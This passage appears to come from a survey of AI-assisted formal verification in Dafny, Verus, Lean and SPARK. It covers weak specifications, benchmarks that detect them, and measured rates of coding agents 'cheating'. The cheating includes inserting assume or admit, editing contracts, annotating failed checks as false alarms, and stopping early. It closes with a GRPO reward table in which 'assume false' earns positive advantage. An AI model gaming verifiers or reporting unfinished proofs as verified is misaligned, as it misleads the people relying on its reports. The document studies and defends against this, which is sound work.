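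Some indirect evidence suggests that few wrong programs got through. Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of these, 38 passed every test, 83 exceeded the time limit and 6 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, but a program that exceeds a limit gives no answer on that test, so this is little evidence that most of the 89 failing programs were correct. Programs timed out partly because the specifications set no limit on running time, which lets a model choose a slow method that is easy to prove, and partly because the Python code that Dafny generates is itself slow.

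### When the protected specification is wrong

All these defences preserve the given specification, including its mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and data source. They found no cheating beyond what their scripts had caught, but about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poorly translated from another language.

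One of the weak ones, written in Lean, was supposed to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be sorted and, for every number `x`, the following:

```
x is in the result  <=>  x is in the input, and the result contains x exactly once
```

A model's program returned an empty list for every input. The left side is false because nothing is in an empty list, and the right side is false because the list contains `x` zero times, so the two sides agree. An empty list is also sorted. The model had not changed the specification, so comparing its file with the original could not have revealed a fault.

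Before releasing LCB-Pro-Dafny, Breen and colleagues had a language model compare its 250 specifications with the original problem statements. The model flagged 14 as not matching, including one that described a set of chosen objects as a sequence without forbidding duplicates. They corrected all 14. They also tried programs that return a constant or an empty value in the 234 cases where this was possible, and none verified.

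A test of that kind would expose `ensures 0 <= m`, since a `Max` that always returns 0 satisfies it, but it would not expose a contract that lacks only the `forall` clause. No constant is an element of every array, so every program that returns a constant would fail to verify. The contract would then look sound, even though the incorrect program `m := a[0]` satisfies it.

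## Weak specifications written by the model

The defences against edited specifications do not apply when the model writes the contract itself, because there is no original to compare it with. Weak contracts are easier to prove than strong ones. A model may write a weak contract because it cannot express the request formally or because a stronger contract failed to verify, and the file looks the same in both cases.

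### Three contracts that accept 0

The weakest contract has no postcondition at all:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny would still check array accesses and termination here, but it has nothing to prove about `m`. A slightly stronger contract adds `ensures m >= 0`, which 0 satisfies. The model can also put that condition in a predicate with a reassuring name:

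```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(a: array<int>, m: int)
{
  m >= 0
}

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

All three versions verify and return 0 for [5, 3, 7]. The version with the predicate is the hardest to catch, because the definition of `MaxCorrect` may be in another file.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use similar examples to argue that the word "verified" mixes up three properties, which developers should measure separately:

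- Verifier acceptance: the verifier reports no errors.
- Specification binding: at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function from the specification file.
- Specification fidelity: the specification expresses what the user asked for.

### The ensures-binding gate

Vempaty and colleagues noticed the problem while building VCG, a system in which one language-model agent writes a Dafny specification and another writes the code in a separate file. Dafny accepted some components whose postconditions did not refer to anything in the specification file. In one, the only postcondition was `result >= 0` and the code set `result` to 0.

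They added a check for specification binding, which they call the ensures-binding gate. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the method's `ensures` clauses, Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in clause Eᵢ. The gate accepts the method if

```
n ≥ 1  ∧  ∃ i, ∃ p ∈ Preds(S) :  p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)
```

The gate requires a method to have at least one postcondition that refers to something from the specification. It reads the parsed program, follows `include` lines to other specification files, and takes under 10 milliseconds per component because it never calls the solver. In an internal audit of VCG before launch, about 27 percent of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate. Vempaty and colleagues say that confirming this figure would require the original records.

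Here is how the gate treats five versions of `Max`, all of which Dafny accepts:

| Contract of `Max` | Gate | Does the contract rule out 0 for [5, 3, 7]? |
|---|---|---|
| no postcondition | rejects | no |
| `ensures m >= 0` | rejects | no |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as `m >= 0` | accepts | no |
| the `forall` and `exists` clauses, written in the method | rejects | yes |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined by the same two clauses | accepts | yes |

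In this table, the gate wrongly accepts the weak `MaxCorrect`. It also wrongly rejects the complete contract written out in the method, because that contract names no predicate. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the gate as a check on structure, not on meaning. It makes most sense in a system like VCG, where it stops the agent writing the code from ignoring another agent's specification. In a project where programmers write their postconditions inline, it would reject good code.

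### A pipeline with 99 percent acceptance

To see how far acceptance and binding can diverge, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025. A language model solves a Python task by writing Dafny, revises the program until Dafny accepts it, and compiles the result to Python. The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7 and the original prompts on three collections of programming tasks, with ten attempts per task:

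| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Of those accepted, passing the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 1,625 programs on HumanEval, but only 86 of them had a postcondition. For the other 1,539, Dafny checked properties such as array bounds and termination, but not whether the result was right.

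The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example is a method without a postcondition, followed by a `Main` method that checks a few results with `expect`. In that style, a model would check `Max` like this:

```dafny
method Main()
{
  var a := new int[3];
  a[0], a[1], a[2] := 5, 3, 7;
  var m := Max(a);
  expect m == 7;
}
```

Dafny would accept this file even if `Max` returned 0, because `expect` is a run-time check. The program would then halt when somebody ran it. Vempaty and colleagues fault the use of the acceptance rate to summarise the pipeline's results, not the pipeline itself.

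The experiment used a single model and had no comparison prompt whose example included a postcondition. The 1.9 percent is therefore a result for one model following one example, and it does not show how often models omit postconditions when asked for them.

Most of the programs were probably correct anyway, since 92.6 percent of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. Among accepted programs, 80.2 percent of those with a postcondition passed, compared with 94.2 percent of those without. This does not show that writing postconditions makes the code worse, because the model may have written them mainly for harder tasks.

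### Verified programs that fail their tests

VCG runs the gate as part of its repair loop, so every component it counts as verified has a postcondition tied to the specification. Vempaty and colleagues ran VCG on two sets of Rust tasks, compiling the Dafny code to Rust. They called a program fully verified if every component had passed both Dafny and the gate, and then ran the program on tests hidden from the model.

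On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.48 percent) failed a hidden test. On 687 LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82 percent) failed.

If the verifier, the compiler and the tests are all correct, a fully verified program can give a wrong answer only when its contract allows that answer. But a test can also fail because the program runs out of time, or because of an error in the translation to Rust, in the code that passes data between the test and the program, or in the expected answer. The paper gives no breakdown of the failures by cause, so some may have had nothing to do with the specification.

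Hidden tests also miss weak contracts. A version of `Max` with a correct loop and the postcondition `m >= 0` passes every test, because the tests run the code but don't check the contract.

### Running a postcondition on right and wrong answers

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests the postcondition itself. Its benchmark has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust solution and a proof. The count differs between versions, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gives 946 for the main set as of September 2026.

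Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust function that returns true or false. For the full contract of `max`, the translation would amount to this:

```rust
fn post(a: &[i32], m: i32) -> bool {
    a.iter().all(|x| *x <= m) && a.iter().any(|x| *x == m)
}
```

The `forall` clause becomes a check of every element, and the `exists` clause becomes a search for one that equals `m`. The function should return true for right answers and false for wrong ones. Here are four possible postconditions, each tried on four answers for [5, 3, 7]:

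| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m >= 0` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `forall` clause only | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| `exists` clause only | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| both clauses | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A postcondition is too weak if it accepts a wrong answer and too strong if it rejects a right one, which would make a correct program fail to verify.

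The test exposes a weak contract only if it tries a wrong answer that the contract accepts. Suppose a contract has only the `exists` clause and the test array is [50, 30, 70]. Changing the right answer, 70, slightly gives 69 or 71, and doubling it gives 140. The `exists` clause rejects all three, so the contract looks complete. Only 50 or 30, which are in the array, would expose the missing `forall` clause.

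Xie and colleagues therefore try to get most of their wrong answers from broken programs. A language model writes five versions of each solution with plausible mistakes, such as a reversed comparison, and the tool cargo-mutants makes further small edits. A `max` with its comparison reversed returns 30, which exposes the weak contract. They make the rest of the wrong answers by changing right answers directly. The median problem has about 270 right answers and 2,610 wrong ones.

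This method found errors that expert reviewers had missed. A coding agent had drafted most of the benchmark's specifications, and at least two people had reviewed each draft. Post2Exe translated 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found that 60 of them accepted a wrong answer. It could not translate the other 152 because they used features it does not support, such as unbounded quantifiers. A manual review of these found 13 more that were incomplete.

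One of the 60 concerned a search for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. The contract specified what must hold if a returned position was -1 and what must hold if it was zero or more, but it did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted [-9, -8]. The binary search in DafnyBench has the same kind of gap.

Reviewers found another common mistake, an implication that runs in only one direction. One problem asks how many burgers of two kinds will use up a given stock of tomato slices and cheese. The contract required that a solution exist if the program returned two numbers, but it did not require the reverse, so a program could return an empty list even when there was a solution. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixed it.

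Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full end-to-end checks to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. To pass, a program needed a precondition equivalent to the benchmark's, a postcondition that passed Post2Exe, correct code and a valid proof. Of these programs, 535 (40.7 percent) passed. Since the other 781 had already passed verification and testing, most presumably failed one of the two specification checks, though the paper gives no breakdown.

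Some of the 781 may still have had useful contracts. The precondition check requires an exact match, so it also fails a contract that accepts more inputs than the benchmark's does. For example, a `Max` that also worked for empty arrays would fail.

### How often models get the specification right

Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write specifications from the English descriptions, with one attempt each. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 57 percent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.7 on 27 percent, and the other eight on less than 23 percent each. From the same descriptions, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98 percent of the problems and Opus 4.7 for 95 percent.

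These scores make weak specifications look more common than they are, because syntax errors caused 72 percent of GPT-5.5's failures and nearly half of Opus 4.7's. Verus rejects a file with a syntax error, so nobody is misled.

A specification that is valid but too weak is more dangerous. When the models had to write everything for the search problem, Opus 4.7 produced a correct binary search whose only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`. Verus accepted the program, and it passed every test. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger contract, but Verus could not prove two assertions in its loop. An evaluation based only on verification and program tests would have passed Opus 4.7 and failed GPT-5.5.

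Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, reduced the problem of syntax errors by letting models work as agents, which could run Verus and revise their specifications. For each of 581 Codeforces problems, the agent writes two functions, `pre_spec` for valid inputs and `post_spec` for right answers. The evaluation checks four things:

- `pre_spec` accepts valid inputs.
- `pre_spec` rejects invalid inputs.
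- `post_spec` accepts right answers.
- `post_spec` rejects wrong answers.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors submit to break each other's programs. If the attacked program gives a wrong answer, the input and that answer become a test that `post_spec` should reject. For each test, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the specification and runs it.

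Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. At least 86 percent of the problems were solved by one or more of the six models, so most of the tasks were feasible.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent if the evaluation had included only tests that a specification should accept. So on about 19 percent of the problems, its specification passed all of those tests but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. The agents had little chance to notice such errors, because a specification should accept all three of the sample tests they could run, and even a `post_spec` that always returned `true` would have passed them.

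GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote wrong specifications for problems it could solve. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification and each input had a single right answer. The model solved 153 of them in Python.

The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it to check 191 incorrect ones, it approved 49, or about a quarter. Systems that use a model as a reviewer, such as AxDafny, may also miss errors.

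The two benchmarks use the same words in opposite senses. A specification that accepts wrong answers is "incomplete" in VeriContest and "unsound" in Verus-SpecGym.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, compared model-written and given contracts more directly. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. They gave each of 303 C functions to three models in three forms. One form had only an English description of the behaviour, and the other two had formal contracts, which the models could change. VeriFast accepted 31.4 percent of the 2,727 results.

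The researchers then judged by hand whether each contract was equivalent to the intended one. Of the 909 contracts the models wrote from English, 114 (12.5 percent) were too weak, compared with only 2 of the 1,818 they wrote from a formal contract.

The 12.5 percent is rough, because the English descriptions were ambiguous and the reviewers initially disagreed about more than 275 results. The models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) are also much older than those in the other studies. Still, the gap between 114 and 2 is large enough to suggest that a formal contract, even one the model may edit, prevents most accidental weakening.

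### Small proof-oriented tests

Post2Exe works only if the postcondition can run as a program. Swamy and Lahiri use the verifier instead. Swamy and Lahiri, in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, describe short programs that call a verified function on a specific input and prove what the answer must be. For `Max`, such a test looks like this:

```dafny
method TestMax()
{
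  var a := new int[3];
  a[0], a[1], a[2] := 5, 3, 7;
  var m := Max(a);
  assert a[2] == 7;
  assert m == 7;
}
```

This test uses `assert` where the earlier `Main` used `expect`, so Dafny has to prove that the result is 7. As with any caller, the proof can use only the contract of `Max`, so the test succeeds only if the contract rules out every other answer.

The full contract passes. The assertion about `a[2]` is there to draw the solver's attention to the index of the largest element.

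Dafny rejects the test under any of the three weak contracts from the start of this section, and under the full contract if either clause is removed. Unlike Post2Exe, the test doesn't require anyone to think of wrong answers such as 5 or 8, because the proof has to exclude every value except 7.

A test can fail even when the contract is strong enough, because the solver may need a hint. In Swamy and Lahiri's test of insertion sort, the program sorts [3, 1, 2], and the proof must show that the result is [1, 2, 3]. The contract requires the result to be sorted and to contain the same elements as the input. That is sufficient, but the proof still needed a lemma showing that only one arrangement of those three numbers is sorted.

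Swamy and Lahiri used these tests to examine AutoCLRS, a library of 52 algorithms and data structures from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the library in F\* and Pulse, an extension of F\* for programs that modify memory. The library has more than 100,000 lines, including roughly 5,000 lines of specifications that a person would need to review. Swamy wrote none of the library himself, and he warns that agents can prove specifications nobody would want.

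Agents also wrote the tests, and the first round found interesting gaps of different kinds in the specifications of eight algorithms.

One weak specification was in a hash table, which stores values under keys in a fixed number of slots. Its `insert` function returns `true` if it stored the key and `false` otherwise. The contract described both results accurately but did not restrict when `insert` could return `false`, so a function that always returned `false` and stored nothing would have met it. The test inserted a key into an empty table with three slots and then searched for it. Because the contract did not guarantee that the insertion would succeed, the agent had to add a branch for failure, which exposed the gap.

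The other was in Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The test used a triangle whose links cost 1, 2 and 3, so the answer should contain the links that cost 1 and 2. The verifier could not prove this, because the postcondition covered little more than array sizes and a few starting values. A separate lemma was supposed to show that the result was the cheapest, but its precondition was too strong for it to be useful.

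After several rounds of criticism from Swamy and Lahiri, the agents repaired the specifications and proofs. The first round had revealed no significant gaps in the other 44 algorithms, but Swamy and Lahiri warn that those algorithms' specifications may still be imprecise, because such small tests may miss parts of a specification.

### What finite tests cannot show

A contract can pass many tests and still be wrong. Here is a version of the `Max` contract with a small addition to the second clause:

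```dafny
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m == 0 || exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

For any array with an element above 0, the first clause forces `m` above 0, so the addition has no effect. The contract passes `TestMax`, and Post2Exe would find that it rejects every wrong answer for [5, 3, 7]. But for [-5, -3] the contract accepts 0 as well as -3. A program that starts its search from 0 instead of `a[0]` therefore meets the contract and returns the wrong answer. A test with only negative numbers would reveal this problem, which more tests with positive numbers would miss.

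Someone has to think of that test, and if one model writes the code, the contract and the tests, it may overlook negative numbers in all three. A model could also fit the contract to the tests, for example by writing one that guarantees only that the result is 7 when the array is [5, 3, 7]. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen agents do this, but they suggest having a separate agent write the tests and hiding them from the agent that writes the specification.

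Agarwal and colleagues found that each additional test of the same kind exposed fewer new errors, because later tests mostly repeated failures that earlier ones had caught. This suggests that their tests had found most of the errors that tests from the same sources could reveal. It does not show that the specifications that passed were correct, and Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about finite tests in general.

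Some properties of a contract can be proved for every input. For `Max`, one could ask Dafny to prove that no two different values of `m` satisfy the contract for the same array. The proof succeeds for the original contract, because each value would have to be at least as large as the other, which makes them equal. It fails for the altered contract, because both 0 and -3 satisfy it for [-5, -3].

This proof shows that the contract allows exactly one answer, but not that the answer is right. A contract requiring `m` to be the last element of the array also allows exactly one answer. It passes `TestMax` because 7 happens to come last, but a second test on [7, 3, 5] would expose the error. The proof also doesn't help with problems that have several right answers, such as finding a shortest route between two towns, because a good contract should accept any of them.

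## When coding agents use escape hatches

The examples so far show which escape hatches language models use, but not how often they use them. Many reports of cheating are anecdotes from people who noticed it while doing something else. Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a rule for counting, and few studies have both.

### Rates measured in 2025

The clearest figures come from *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025). Its 849 proof tasks are drawn from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task is a single file with the proof of one function removed. The model must write a new proof without changing the contract or the executable code. The files average 947 lines, about half of them specification.

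Yang and colleagues ran each model as a coding agent, which can read files, run commands and revise its work until it decides to stop. The agent could run Verus, search Verus's standard library and run a cheat checker on its own file. In the prompt, the researchers banned `assume`, `admit`, new axioms and changes to contracts or executable code. They also told the agent to run the checker before finishing and to undo any illegal changes.

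| Model | Tasks proved | Cheated, without the checker | Cheated, with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | not reported | under 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2% | under 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 14% | under 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7% | under 1.5% |

A model counts as having "cheated" if it added a bypass construct or changed a contract, whatever its reason. If the figures cover all 849 tasks, Sonnet 4 cheated on about 119 without the checker and at most 12 with it.

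The checker may not have been the only difference between the two conditions. Yang and colleagues also describe a run in which they removed both the checker and the library, and the higher rates may come from that run. An agent that cannot look up a lemma fails more often, which gives it more occasions to cheat. If the researchers counted cheating with the same checker, both columns exclude any trick it cannot detect.

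They also built a second system, in which a program directs the model through the proof one step at a time. It raised o4-mini's success rate from 17 to 41 percent, but they report no cheating rates for it.

### Models released in 2026

The closest figures for newer models are in *TLA-Verus*, which tested eleven models, most of them released in 2026. One of its test sets, VerusBench, has 150 small programs. Each model made three separate tries at each program, with up to ten verification attempts per try, and returned the whole file every time.

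The researchers classified the failures on programs that a model never solved. In about 5 percent of these 1,065 failed tries, Verus had accepted the file, but the cheat checker rejected it because the model had edited the task's code or specification. The models differed widely (the last column is calculated from the percentages):

| Model | Failed tries | Rejected for an edit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
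| GPT-5.6-terra | 66 | 27% | 18 |
| Grok-4.5 | 21 | 24% | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 14% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 114 | 10% | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 87 | 6% | 5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 63 | 5% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 318 | 2% | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 324 | 1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol-pro | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they can't be compared with the rates in *VeruSAGE*. For GPT-5.6-terra, 18 of 450 tries is 4 percent. The true figure could be as high as 16 percent, because the researchers did not classify about 55 failed tries on programs that the model solved in another try. They also have no separate category for added `assume` statements. The three models at the bottom failed too rarely for their zeros to mean much.

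On the longer tasks that the researchers built themselves, the model returned only the body of the proof, and a script inserted it into the original file. Edits to the task made up 0 to 1 percent of the failures on these tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, so the reply format may not be the only reason for the low share.

### Accounts from practice

AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has an interest in how well AI agents work with them. The same product manager, Tony Aiello, wrote both of its 2026 accounts, and neither includes a rate.

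In AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), Aiello had an agent translate part of a drone-coordination platform from C++ into about a thousand lines of SPARK. The translation went well. He then asked the agent to prove the code free of run-time errors, which AdaCore calls the Silver level. After a good deal of time, the agent had proved almost nothing and had "littered" the code with `pragma Annotate` justifications for the failed checks.

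A version of `Gap` in SPARK shows what such a justification can hide:

```ada
G := M - A (A'First);
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "overflow check might fail",
                 "the difference is always small");
```

If the array contains -2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, in that order, the difference is 4,000,000,000, which does not fit in a 32-bit integer. GNATprove correctly reported the check, but the annotation marks it as a false alarm.

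Some of Aiello's code also had real errors. The agent had copied a bug from the C++ that could make the area seen by a sensor almost infinitely wide or give it a negative width, so no honest proof of that code was possible. Aiello does not say whether the agent had justified the checks that failed because of this bug.

He gives four other reasons for the failure. The agent had written deeply nested loops and used number types with no useful limits, proofs about floating-point arithmetic are hard, and SPARK includes little information about trigonometric functions. He spent a couple of weeks working through these problems with the agent. Later, the agent completed the proof automatically when given a first draft of written advice.

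AdaCore's *memcp* (2026), published four months later, describes a hobby server that stores memories for AI agents. An agent wrote all the code, and Aiello reviewed it. The finished program reached Silver with no `pragma Assume` and no justified checks. Aiello credits newer models with much of the improvement. But this program mostly handles text, while the earlier one involved a lot of geometry, so the two projects don't show how much of the difference came from the models.

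A program without these constructs can still depend on assumptions. *memcp* calls a database written in C, and GNATprove has to assume that the contracts for those calls are correct. The agent declared one of the database functions, which returns the number of rows changed, as an ordinary function. SPARK assumes that an ordinary function returns the same result whenever its arguments are the same, which is false here because the database changes between calls. GNATprove had issued warnings about problems at the boundary with the C code, but the agent had ignored all 148 warnings in the project until Aiello intervened.

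Another anecdote comes from *Ripple* (2026), which describes a Lean library on computing with chemical reaction networks, written mostly by AI agents. The library's developers found that agents sometimes added a hypothesis that quietly assumed the theorem's conclusion. They call this "especially common with GPT-5.4-era agents" but give no counts. In Dafny, the equivalent would be a lemma whose `requires` line repeats its `ensures` line.

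### Difficulty

According to Verus's guide, cheating "happens a lot when the proof task is difficult". The guide gives no rate, and its recommended prompt resembles a shortened version of the one in *VeruSAGE*, so the remark may be based on the same experience. Yang and colleagues similarly observed that, even when agents had the checker, those that could not work out a proof tended to cheat by leaving an `assume`, an `admit` or an axiom in place of the missing part.

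Difficulty plausibly drives cheating, since a model that has found a proof doesn't need an assumption, but the evidence for this is an observation and not a test. The data for a test may exist, because the projects vary widely in difficulty. Sonnet 4 proved 86 percent of the tasks from one library and 24 percent of those from a controller that uses it. If difficulty drives cheating, the cheating rate should be much higher on the controller, but Yang and colleagues report only the overall rate for each model.

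Difficulty cannot explain the differences between models. GPT-5 proved fewer tasks than Sonnet 4, so the tasks were presumably harder for it, yet it cheated far less often. In *TLA-Verus*, the two weakest models had hundreds of failures but hardly any accepted files in which they had edited the task. Most of their failed files contained syntax errors. A model has to write valid Verus to cheat successfully, so cheating may be most common among models that can write the language but cannot finish the proof.

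### Instructions

None of these studies ran the same tasks with and without a ban on `assume`, so the effect of the ban alone is unknown, but it is clearly not enough to stop models from using `assume`. If Yang and colleagues kept the ban in the prompt when they removed the checker, as their description suggests, Sonnet 4 broke an explicit rule on about one task in seven.

The same prompt told the agent to keep editing until Verus showed no errors. Taken literally, this does not permit an agent to stop without a proof, but GPT-5 did. On the controller, the hardest project, GPT-5 ran Verus about five times per task and finished in under three minutes on average, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it nearly 14 times and took more than 12 minutes. The Verus guide notes that GPT-5 gives up easily and suggests that some users may like this. If an agent gives up and leaves a file that fails verification, users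 can tell that the code isn't verified.

GPT-5 may cheat less often because it gives up more readily, but the models also differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare the same model under two prompts, only one of which allows it to submit an unfinished proof.

An agent that is allowed to report failure may do so mistakenly. In *TLA-Verus*, an agent had to prove that a protocol for electing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders in the same term. It declared the property false and supplied a ten-step counterexample. A second model reviewed the claim and rejected it because the protocol did not allow the first step. The agent then proved the property in one more round. The proof showed that the property held because a faulty specification prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate.

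*Vero* makes such reports easier to trust by accepting a machine-checked proof that a specification cannot be met. Suppose somebody forgot the precondition of `Max`. An agent could show that the `exists` postcondition is impossible for an empty array:

```dafny
lemma NoAnswer(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires a.Length == 0
  ensures !exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
}
```

Dafny can verify this without help, so the person who wrote the specification does not have to trust the agent's claim. While *Vero*'s developers were building the benchmark, such proofs revealed several errors that their own review had missed.

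### Imitation

Experts use temporary assumptions too. One expert in the study by Jain and colleagues said they start with the contract, add `assume(false)`, and then fill in invariants and assertions.

Jain and colleagues measured what share of the time the experts worked with part of a proof deferred, either by an assumption or by commenting out code. In the two F\* sessions where the expert planned the specification first, the share averaged 77 percent. Both sessions succeeded, and this group had the shortest median time. In the other F\* sessions, the share averaged 63 percent for experts who ran the verifier very often and 28 percent for the rest. The study covers only 17 sessions, too few to show that deferring work makes people faster.

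An agent might start a proof with a temporary assumption, as these experts do, and never remove it. This explanation is an inference, and it is doubtful if the model learned only from finished proofs. Jain and colleagues point out that finished code does not show these habits, so such a model would rarely have seen a temporary assumption.

Models do see other material, though. The Verus guide teaches the technique, and people publish unfinished work. Yang and colleagues found 17 functions in the Atmosphere operating system whose long, partial proofs still contained one or two `assume` statements. None of these studies tested the explanation by training models with and without such examples. There is better evidence that models copy what is in the prompt. In the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, they copied an example that had no postcondition.

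### Feedback

Verus gives the same success message for a proof and an assumption, so an agent that receives only that message cannot tell that anything is wrong.

This is the only one of the four explanations supported by something close to a controlled comparison. In *VeruSAGE*, the same models worked with and without a checker that reported illegal changes, and cheating fell from 14, 7 and 2 percent without it to under 1.5 percent with it. But the agents were also instructed to use the checker. They may have responded to its reports, or the instruction may have reminded them that somebody cared about cheating. A run with the same instruction and a checker that always answered "no problems found" would separate the two effects.

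Agents with both the checker and the library also produced more real proofs. GPT-5 proved 26 percent more tasks than it did with neither, Sonnet 4 proved 24 percent more and Sonnet 4.5 proved 9 percent more. GPT-5 also spent 53 percent more time per task. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 gave up early less often, but Yang and colleagues cannot say how much of this was due to the checker.

Detailed error messages do not replace a cheat checker. In *TLA-Verus*, each try allowed up to ten attempts, and models saw Verus's full errors after each failed one. A try ended as soon as Verus accepted the file, and the checker looked for forbidden edits only afterward. GPT-5.6-terra used all ten attempts in 73 percent of its failed tries, and the other 27 percent match the share that the checker rejected. In those cases, the model was apparently never told that its edit had broken a rule, so it could not undo it.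 Ma and colleagues let their models see which proof obligations failed and where, and also let them request an audit of the file before submitting.

### Disclosed and undisclosed assumptions

An unfinished proof is a problem only if somebody takes it for a finished one. Here is a body for `Max`, with the full contract, that an agent might leave behind:

```dafny
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
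    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assume exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m;
```

The agent could report that `Max` is verified and that Dafny found no errors, or that it proved the first postcondition and assumed the second because it could not find the missing invariant. The file is the same either way, but the user learns what remains to be done only from the second report. It also helps if the agent leaves Dafny's warning about the assumption on.

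The published cheating rates do not make this distinction. Yang and colleagues count a leftover `assume` as cheating even when it stands for the missing part of a partial proof. They do not report what the agents said about their work when they stopped, so some agents may have pointed out the gap. Aiello likewise does not say how his agent described the checks it had justified. These accounts do not show how many agents presented unfinished work as complete, or whether any meant to deceive.

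*Fewer Assumptions by Design* is an example of full disclosure. The researchers worked with Claude on the proof of a doubly linked list and tracked the number of `assume` statements as it fell from 75 to 11. In the final run, Verus verified 45 functions with no errors. The paper reports the 11 remaining assumptions alongside that result and explains that they all concern one unproved link, between following pointers through the list and counting positions in it.

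Even a change to the specification can be legitimate if the agent reports it. One lemma in Atmosphere stated that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the remainder does not contain that element's value. This is false for [1, 1]. After several failed attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found this counterexample and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. A cheat checker would reject the edit because it weakens the postcondition. But the model reported the problem, along with similar ones in four other lemmas, and human experts confirmed all five.

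A script could check whether an agent has disclosed its open assumptions. The agent would submit a list of them with the file, and the script would compare the list with the assumptions in the code. A file with no assumptions would count as finished, and one whose assumptions are all listed would count as unfinished. Only unlisted assumptions would count as cheating. This would give an agent a permitted way to stop before finishing, though none of these studies has tried it.

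Partial proofs can be worth keeping. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 17 unfinished Atmosphere proofs that Yang and colleagues gave it, but only six when it started from scratch. People had written those partial proofs, and ones written by a model may be less useful. In a trial on two other tasks, Sonnet 4.5 took 20 and 39 minutes to finish proofs that o4-mini had begun, compared with 2 and 16 minutes when it started from scratch.

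## Using the verifier's verdict to train models

Developers also use program verifiers to train models, and then an escape hatch can affect more than one proof. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training changes the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. One common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same task by computing an advantage for each:

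```
advantage = (reward - mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The simplest reward is 1 if the verifier reports no errors and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes four attempts at `Max`:

| Attempt | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct loop without its `exists` invariant | yes | 0 | -1 |
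| a program that does not compile | yes | 0 | -1 |
| `m := a[0]`, with the `forall` postcondition deleted | none | 1 | +1 |
| `m := 0; assume false;` | none | 1 | +1 |

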